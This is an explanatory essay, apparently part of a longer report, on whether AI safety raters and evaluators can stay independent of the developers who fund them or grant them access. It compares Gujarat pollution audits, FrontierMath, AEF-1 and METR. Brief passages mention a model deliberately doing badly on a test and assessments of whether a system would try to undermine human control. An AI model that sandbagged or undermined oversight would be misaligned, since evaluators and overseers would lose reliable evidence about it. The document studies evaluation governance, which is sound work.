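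The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the result was obvious and that the old system was too poor a comparison. The second objection matters for AI because auditors who sell reports for less than the cost of the tests have more room to improve than a more accurate AI rater would. If an AI rater's results were false in 5% of cases instead of 29%, the same proportional reduction would remove 4 percentage points instead of 23, and might not justify the same expense. The first objection is weaker, because nearly all audit markets still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

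Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects whom, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL describes how the state introduced the system but reports no new measurements of accuracy. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and re-checkers who work in the same industry for years have more time to start colluding than they had in the two-year experiment.

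### Options for AI ratings

These cases suggest six designs for a safety rater. The first three change the rater itself, and some AI evaluators have already written conflict-of-interest rules of this kind. The other three change its relationship with developers.

| Design | What it prevents | Evidence from other industries | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | Sales staff pressing testers | US credit-rating rule, with violations years later | Senior managers oversee both sides |
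| Separate pay | Testers earning more when customers are happy | EU credit-rating rule, effect unmeasured | The rater still needs customers |
| Separate company | Advice and ratings for the same client | ESG Ratings Regulation, too new to judge | Both companies may have the same owner |
| Pooled funding | Developers paying for leniency | Part of the Gujarat package | Developers may leave the pool |
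| Random assignment | Developers choosing a lenient rater | Part of the Gujarat package | Few raters may be qualified |
| Re-testing | False or careless results | Part of the Gujarat package | Both testers may make the same mistake |

Pooled funding and random assignment solve different problems. Letting developers choose their raters can distort published scores even when every rater is honest and paid from a common pool. Suppose five such raters use slightly different methods and would report failure rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% for the same model. A developer that can choose will pick the rater that reports 3%. With random assignment, the expected result is 5%.

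Re-testing works only if getting caught is expensive. Let g be what a rater gains from a false report, q the chance of a re-test, d the chance that the re-test exposes the problem, and L what the rater loses if it does. A rater who cares only about money will be honest if

q · d · L > g

In Gujarat q was 20%, so if a re-test exposes 80% of false reports, L must be more than 6.25 times g. A rater that could win a $200,000 contract by being lenient would have to risk losing more than $1.25 million. A small fine wouldn't be enough, but exclusion from all future work might be. Re-testing half of all ratings would reduce the necessary loss to $500,000, but testing would cost much more.

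The re-test also has to be large enough to distinguish a false report from random error. Suppose a rater reports a 2% failure rate for a model whose true rate is 5%. With 500 prompts in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so chance alone would probably not produce a 3-point gap. With 100 prompts in each, it is about 2.6 points, and an honest rater could easily produce the same gap by chance.

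Outside re-tests are probably a better use of a small rater's resources than elaborate internal divisions. Three people who share an office can't meaningfully separate sales from testing, but they can give another organisation their prompts and the models' responses.

### A plan for a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes pooled funding for AI assessments. The leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, could provide the initial money.

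Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. That is close to what large American companies pay their financial auditors on average. But those spending figures appear to cover everything the companies build, so the share for general-purpose AI could be much smaller. A developer that rents computing power instead of buying it might owe very little under this formula, even if its models were among the most capable. A levy on total computing spending would be fairer.

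The fund would also set minimum standards for assessors, including red-teaming experience and good security. Assessors would move to a different developer after a fixed period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie also want secure test environments where assessors can study a model without being able to steal it.

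The plan's supporters recognise some difficulties. Competitors who pool money may break antitrust law, which is one reason to put a separate nonprofit in charge. Assessors may still own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job at one they are testing. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer lower premiums to developers that pass assessments, but they accept that AI risks could be too widespread for ordinary insurance to cover.

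A more basic problem is that the contributions appear to be voluntary. If one company pays a third of the budget, the fund's managers will know that an embarrassing report could lose them that money, even though assessors never deal with the company about money. A binding multi-year commitment, or a levy collected by governments, would reduce this pressure. Koivula and Tlaie also have an interest in the subject, because such a fund could end up paying organisations like the ones where they were fellows. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index*, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which works on measuring AI risk.

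The money would also run out quickly. Suppose the fund has $50 million a year, a thorough assessment costs $1 million, and the fund re-tests one model in five at the same price. It could assess about 41 models a year, but if 12 developers each released a model every month, there would be 144. The fund would have to choose among them, and choosing by popularity would bring usage data back into the process.

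The plan also doesn't assign assessors at random. A fund that picks assessors by judgement can match a biology specialist to a model with worrying biological skills, but developers can lobby the fund for the assessor they prefer. The fund could avoid this by listing qualified assessors for each subject and drawing one at random.

### Where the comparison fails

A factory's chimney changes slowly, but an AI developer may update its model, its filters or its standing instructions every week. In Gujarat, half of the re-checks in the new system took place more than 10 days after the audit. In that time an AI system could change so much that a different result would not show whether the original rater was honest. The developer would have to keep a frozen copy available for re-testing, and the rating would have to name the exact version. Customers may be using a newer version by then, so the rater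 should also run a shorter test after each update.

Raters also depend on developers for access. They may need advance copies, versions without safety filters or permission to send dangerous requests, and a developer can give a friendly rater more of these than a critical one. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the developer can still cooperate more readily with an assessor it likes. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, only about 70% of the plants in the experiment submitted one in a given year, and the reform didn't noticeably increase that share. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably lose some of the developers that most needed testing.

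The credit-rating limit on large clients would be very hard to apply to AI. No client may supply 10% or more of a rater's revenue, so a rater whose clients all pay the same needs at least 11 of them. The *AI Safety Index* graded only nine companies. A rater funded entirely by fees from those nine would break the limit with at least one of them, so it would need other income, such as public money or subscriptions from buyers.

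Pollution auditors also have an agreed way to measure pollution. Two laboratories that test the same water should get nearly the same result, so a large difference suggests cheating or carelessness. But two honest AI raters can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, or find different weaknesses because they tried different attacks. If their pay depended on agreement with a re-test, as it did in Gujarat, raters might avoid unusual tests that could reveal a new danger. A payment scheme could reduce this risk by having re-testers repeat the original rater's tests instead of designing new ones, and by paying raters separately for new failures that others can reproduce.

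Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the worst plants. A poor AI safety rating usually carries no such penalty, so the developer will have little reason to improve its system unless buyers, insurers or regulators act on the rating.

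## Can a safety benchmark with commercial backing be independent?

Even if a rater keeps its sales staff away from its testers, it can still be afraid to publish a developer's bad result when it needs that developer's money or models for next year's tests.

### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it found, developers ran 68% themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

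The same outside evaluators appear in several companies' model cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test. Much of the funding comes from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance would produce. This isn't evidence that funders influenced any scores, because few donors care about AI evaluation and few organisations can do it, so the same names would probably recur even if no donor tried to influence the evaluators.

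The map also depends on what developers choose to cite. If an outsider publishes a test with embarrassing results and no system card mentions it, the test isn't on the map. A quick automated test and a month of expert work each count as one evaluation, and funding can be traced only when evaluators or funders disclose it. So the 68% describes the evidence companies present with their models, not all the testing people do.

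Outside evaluators matter more for harms that developers rarely write about. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas, including environmental impact.

Depending on a few funders can also make an evaluator's income unstable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI companies' safety methods work, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Part of the drop in revenue may be an accounting effect, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. Even so, at 2024's rate of spending, the remaining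 assets would have lasted little more than two years. By September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

### Four ratings with company ties

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, not a safety benchmark, but it is the best-known case of a developer paying for a benchmark without the public knowing. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner.

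OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them, and it withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a further safeguard. Like AILuminate's hidden prompts, those 50 could reveal whether a developer had trained on the rest.

However, 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen. The standard error of the gap between that score and its score on 50 randomly chosen held-out problems is

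√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The model's held-out score would have to fall to about 12% before chance became an unlikely explanation. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%, but that doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems.

Epoch AI now lists its clients in *our funding*. The list includes the original FrontierMath work for OpenAI and two OpenAI projects from 2026: a data audit and a verifier for open problems. It also includes a 2026 FrontierMath evaluation for Google DeepMind, whose models compete with OpenAI's. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers in November 2024 could have learned from a client list that OpenAI had paid, but they would also have needed to know that OpenAI could see the answers.

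Common Sense Media, the American nonprofit behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates films, games and AI products for families. It has a different kind of tie, to OpenAI. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with the company to write guidance for parents and help choose family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's store. In January 2026 the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's safety with AI. Both arrangements were public from the start.

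In November 2025, after tests with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT, made by its partner OpenAI, and three rival chatbots were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. This is some evidence of independence, although criticising four companies at once does less harm to a rater's relationship with any one of them. A partnership could also affect choices that readers never see, such as which product to test first.

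Design Arena, a start-up's site, scores AI models mainly on users' votes for their designs. Voters don't see the models' names, which keeps companies' reputations from influencing the vote, as on Arena, but the scores still depend on what voters like. A sign-up page that hides the cancellation link may look cleaner than one that shows it, so a model that produces dark patterns could do well. The site ranks designs, not safety, so a buyer who treated its ranking as a sign of trustworthiness would be misusing it.

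Microsoft rates products that it sells. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the company would add safety to the leaderboard on which its cloud customers compare models by quality, cost and speed. Microsoft has less reason to protect most of the models on its list than their developers do, because a customer put off by one may buy another from Microsoft. But it would gain more from some of those sales than from others, because it also makes its own models and owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025.

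Microsoft's main safeguard is its use of published benchmarks, including one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons and one that tests whether a model recognises hateful text. Anyone with access to the same models can repeat the tests. Microsoft could still favour its own products without changing any results, by choosing benchmarks on which they do well.

### When the rater sells training data

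A company that sells training data to AI developers has another conflict of interest if it also ranks their models. Scale AI, which paid people to write and label data for developers, launched leaderboards with private prompts in 2024. The machine learning researchers Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini argued in 2025 that private data curators like Scale AI should not be trusted as evaluators.

A benchmark curator that also sells training data may favor its customers because it wants to keep them. It can also help them by accident, without leaking any test questions. If the same people write the training data and the test prompts, a customer's model learns how those people phrase a dangerous request and what they consider a good refusal. Suppose the customer's model refuses 96% of harmful requests written in the curator's style and 88% of those written in other styles, while a rival refuses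 92% of both. The customer's model would rank above the rival on the curator's leaderboard, though it is probably less safe in actual use.

An outsider could look for this effect by comparing customers' scores on the curator's tests with their scores on other people's, but data companies often keep their customer lists confidential. Ownership is easier to see. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose rankings included Meta's models.

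### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own rules for working with developers. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent tests. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum, a network of outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped develop AEF-1 and describes how it meets five of the standard's main conditions.

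SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Its report lists the versions it received and states whether the access was good enough.

A developer may pay the costs of an assessment, but the payment must not depend on the result. No developer may control the evaluator organisationally or financially. SecureBio discloses whether it was paid for each assessment, along with any other conflicts of interest.

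The evaluator chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own report. SecureBio shows the developer the report before publication so the developer can identify confidential business information.

The evaluator should publish which tests it ran, which tools and settings it used, and what it found. SecureBio also reports how long it had to test the model and how any limits on time or access may have affected its judgement.

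The evaluator may withhold trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but a developer may not remove a finding because it is unflattering. If the evaluator leaves something out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

These conditions allow a developer to be the evaluator's customer but not to pay for a good result. An evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope for another contract. SecureBio also keeps some tasks private, gives developers only summary statistics so they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids them to train on any of its tests.

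The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like its employees'. Under these terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. Developers should embed several organisations, let them speak directly to the board, and accept funding arrangements that continue even after a critical report. They may request only temporary redactions, and only for specific reasons such as security or privacy.

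At least one current arrangement may not meet those terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. If that work continues, it seems to count as other significant business.

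### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are much less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between these organisations. He asks whether people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to assess BP and Shell if it had similar ties to the oil industry.

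Bak-Coleman examined the AEF-1 checklist in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) after people involved in the Forum pointed him to it. One question on the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left a developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

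This gap has already mattered. One member of METR's team was talking to Anthropic about a job during an assessment of the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman takes the example from METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn of the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. In another case, the checklist for a report that covered OpenAI didn't include a contributor's recent employment there.

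AEF-1 also bars financial or organisational control by the developer under test, but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The example does show that commercial influence might make a rating too harsh, rather than too generous, when the rater has ties to a competitor.

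American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy that rule by letting people with similar ties help design tests but not decide what the results mean.

Bak-Coleman raises two further problems that a longer questionnaire can't fully solve. An evaluator may soften a report so that the developer will invite it back, and a donor may own shares in the company under assessment, which AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from an investor's charity, and receives a generous job offer from the company halfway through the assessment. No question on the checklist is specific enough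 to reveal any of this.

METR's existing policies address part of the criticism. It accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations from their employees or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the developers. Its donation ban also doesn't cover investors, and it receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

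None of these examples shows that a conflict changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether outsiders have reason to trust the findings. METR applies a similar test to itself, asking whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading every detail of the conflicts. Many reasonable people would trust an assessment materially less if they learned that the evaluator was in job talks with the company being assessed.

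Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years and about job offers, and treat competitors the same way as the developer under test. Excluding everyone who has ever worked at a leading AI company would be much harder, because many of the people who understand these systems learned about them there. Barring people only from assessing their former employers would lose far less expertise.

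### Keeping commercial inputs out

One response is to refuse all help from companies. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* states that Fathom, a nonprofit that works on how to evaluate AI, takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Nobody then has to guess whether a corporate grant affected its work. The argument for refusing help is strongest when the help is money, since credit rating agencies gave higher ratings after issuers began to pay them.

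A rater that tests only released models can come close to full exclusion by opening ordinary accounts, paying the normal price and writing its own prompts. It would avoid the conflicts that surrounded FrontierMath, though FrontierMath might not have existed without OpenAI's money. To adopt this policy, Arena would have to give up the AI labs that provide its revenue, and Microsoft would have to stop selling the models it ranks.

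Excluding all commercial input works badly before a model is released, because evaluators cannot buy access to it. METR refuses developers' money but still needs their permission to test unreleased models. A rule that banned every commercial input would end these assessments, leaving the developers' own tests as the only evidence about a model until the public was already using it.

### Managing them with rules

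The Forum accepts some commercial inputs and tries to limit what they can affect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly aims to separate funders from evaluators, and treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or choose who does. This proposal resembles the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, but adds accreditation.

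Rules could have prevented much of the trouble with FrontierMath. OpenAI could have paid for the problems without seeing the solutions, and Epoch could have refused a contract that kept the payment secret. Rules would help less with Microsoft's ranking. An outside panel could choose the benchmarks, but Microsoft would still decide where the safety score appeared on the page and whether customers saw it before the price.

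AEF-1's main weakness is enforcement. Evaluators complete the checklist themselves, and the Forum that wrote it is made up of evaluators. A published checklist lets critics such as Bak-Coleman compare the answers with the facts, but an evaluator that answers badly risks only embarrassment. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when someone other than the firms they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

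Formal rules can also make a weak assessment look official. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed third-party assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A developer that has passed an accredited but narrow test may be able to argue in court that it took reasonable care.

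### Publishing the evidence

If readers can check the evidence, it matters less who paid for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evidence about the risk of people losing control of AI systems should be public. The science is young and has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. If an outsider reports only that a company passed, readers therefore have to trust that person's judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

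Microsoft's ranking does fairly well by this standard because others can rerun its public benchmarks and dispute the choice of benchmarks. Customers can also see that Microsoft sells the models. FrontierMath did badly at first because the disclosure came more than a month after the benchmark, and readers couldn't check its private problems.

Even when a benchmark promptly discloses its funding, readers can't tell how much to adjust the scores. If the funder scores 82 and its closest competitor scores 80, a reader doesn't know whether to subtract one point, five or none from the funder's score. Reproducing the test would settle the question, but few buyers can do that.

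Some evidence also has to stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they relied heavily on redacted evidence. Readers know how much they are missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

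These terms were still better than those for an earlier METR review of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the reviewers' work or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and the review was quite critical of the report. But readers can learn about such a veto only when the company doesn't use it, because the disclosure is in the review itself.

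### No funder is neutral

Others doubt that replacing company funding with charitable or government funding solves the problem. Much of the philanthropy for AI safety comes from people who became rich in technology, and some of it depends directly on AI companies. Stan reports that the next wave of donations is on hold until two of these companies go public. Donors could then have more to give if the share prices rose.

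A donor's small stake in a developer can matter more than its grant to an evaluator. Suppose a donor owns 1% of a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If a damning report would cut the developer's value by $5 billion, the donor would lose $50 million on paper, five times the annual grant. The donor may never mention this to anyone, and may want the report published anyway, but an outsider can't tell whether either is true.

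Governments and international bodies have interests too. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after the Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese AI, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may prefer mild reports about them. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that members of a UN panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

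Some sources of money are worse than others. A developer has a direct interest in its own model's score. A foundation with many causes or a government with many voters usually has a weaker interest, and sometimes an opposite one. An evaluator can also protect itself by having several funders. Offending a sole funder could close the organisation, but offending one of ten equal funders would cost it only 10% of its budget.

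That protection depends on the funders having different interests. If the ten donors all hold shares in the same AI company, one report could offend them all, and a fall in that company's share price could leave them all with less to give. METR's funders include a British government institute, old American foundations such as Pew and Packard, and donors from the technology and trading industries. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing one supporter, though many smaller evaluators couldn't.

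### Six kinds of commercial input

The inputs that make up commercial backing vary widely in how easily an evaluator can replace them and how well outsiders can check them. Arguments about independence often treat them all as one thing.

| Input | Could an outsider detect bias? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sometimes, by comparing raters with different funders | Subscriptions, public money, mixed donations or a pooled fund |
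| Model access | Rarely, because only the developer knows what it withheld | Ordinary accounts after release, but no good substitute before it |
| Expertise | Partly, from work histories and declared interests | Academics and specialists from other fields, with less inside knowledge |
| Harm lists | Usually, if the rater publishes the list and its reasons | Laws, incident records and independent experts |
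| Test material | Often, by comparing scores on the material with scores on fresh prompts | Prompts that the rater writes or commissions |
| Usage logs | Rarely, because the company controls the full set | Conversations that users donate, though these are few and unrepresentative |

Financial bias is hard to prove in AI safety ratings because there are so few companies and raters. A researcher studying bonds can compare thousands of ratings from agencies with different customers. With nine AI developers and a handful of raters, an honest difference in method could look like favouritism.

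A biased list of harms is much easier to spot. Readers could see that the list Artificial Analysis drew up with its industry partners left out sycophancy, and could look for another test that covered it. The list may still have gaps that nobody notices, but no company can stop a rival rater from adding a harm.

A developer that supplies test prompts may have already trained its model on them, and may have chosen prompts that the model handles well. A rater can check for both by writing, say, 500 new prompts on the same subjects. If the developer's model fails 2% of the supplied prompts and 6% of the new ones, while competing models fail about 5% of each, the supplied prompts probably favour that developer.

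Expertise is harder to replace. A biologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, but may not know that a model can deliberately do badly on a test. Former employees of AI companies know more about such problems, but they may also have friends, shares or job prospects at their old companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), SE Gyges points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for financial auditors applied.

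### Why access is harder to remove than a usage figure

A rater can remove a popularity figure from its formula in an afternoon and prove that it has done so. Dependence on access affects the test results themselves. If a stands for the access a developer gives, u for the usage data and x(a) for the test results, then

Score = f(x(a), u)

The rater can run an invariance test on its own computer, using any values it likes for the usage data. To find out how much its level of access affects the results, it would have to compare them with results obtained under a different level of access. If that access includes a version of the model without safeguards or the developer's internal records, only the developer can provide it.

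A developer that gives a safety evaluator more access can end up with a worse rating. Suppose two models each have ten serious flaws. One developer gives the evaluator employee-level access, and the evaluator finds eight. The other offers only the public service, and the evaluator finds three. A table of known flaws would make the more open developer look worse and give both a reason to offer less access next time. The rater can avoid this by showing the level of access beside each result and ranking models only against others it tested at the same level.

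Access can also distort the published record even when every evaluator writes what it believes. Suppose ten evaluators tend to be friendly towards a developer and ten tend to be critical. Each year the developer renews access for 90% of the friendly ones and 60% of the critical ones. After three years, about seven friendly evaluators and two critical ones still have access, so the critical share has fallen from half to less than a quarter.

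An outsider would struggle to notice this. Companies rarely announce whom they didn't invite back, and there are innocent reasons to end an engagement, such as poor security or slow work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Gyges similarly objects to embedded evaluators because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

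More money can only slightly reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. With a larger budget, METR could buy more computing power and hire more staff, but it couldn't buy an unreleased model from a company that didn't want to share it. A legal right to test would help more, because the developer could then refuse only on grounds that a regulator or court accepted. Some researchers have called for a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. This would help mainly with released models, because protection from lawsuits doesn't give testers access.

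Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access, since a careless evaluator could leak a model's inner workings to a competitor or a hostile government. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model on secure hardware, where evaluators would use a standard interface to examine its internal computations without receiving the model itself. The system would also limit how much information they could take away. If the design worked, developers could no longer refuse deep access on the grounds that it would expose their secrets, and a regulator could require them to offer every qualified evaluator the same interface.
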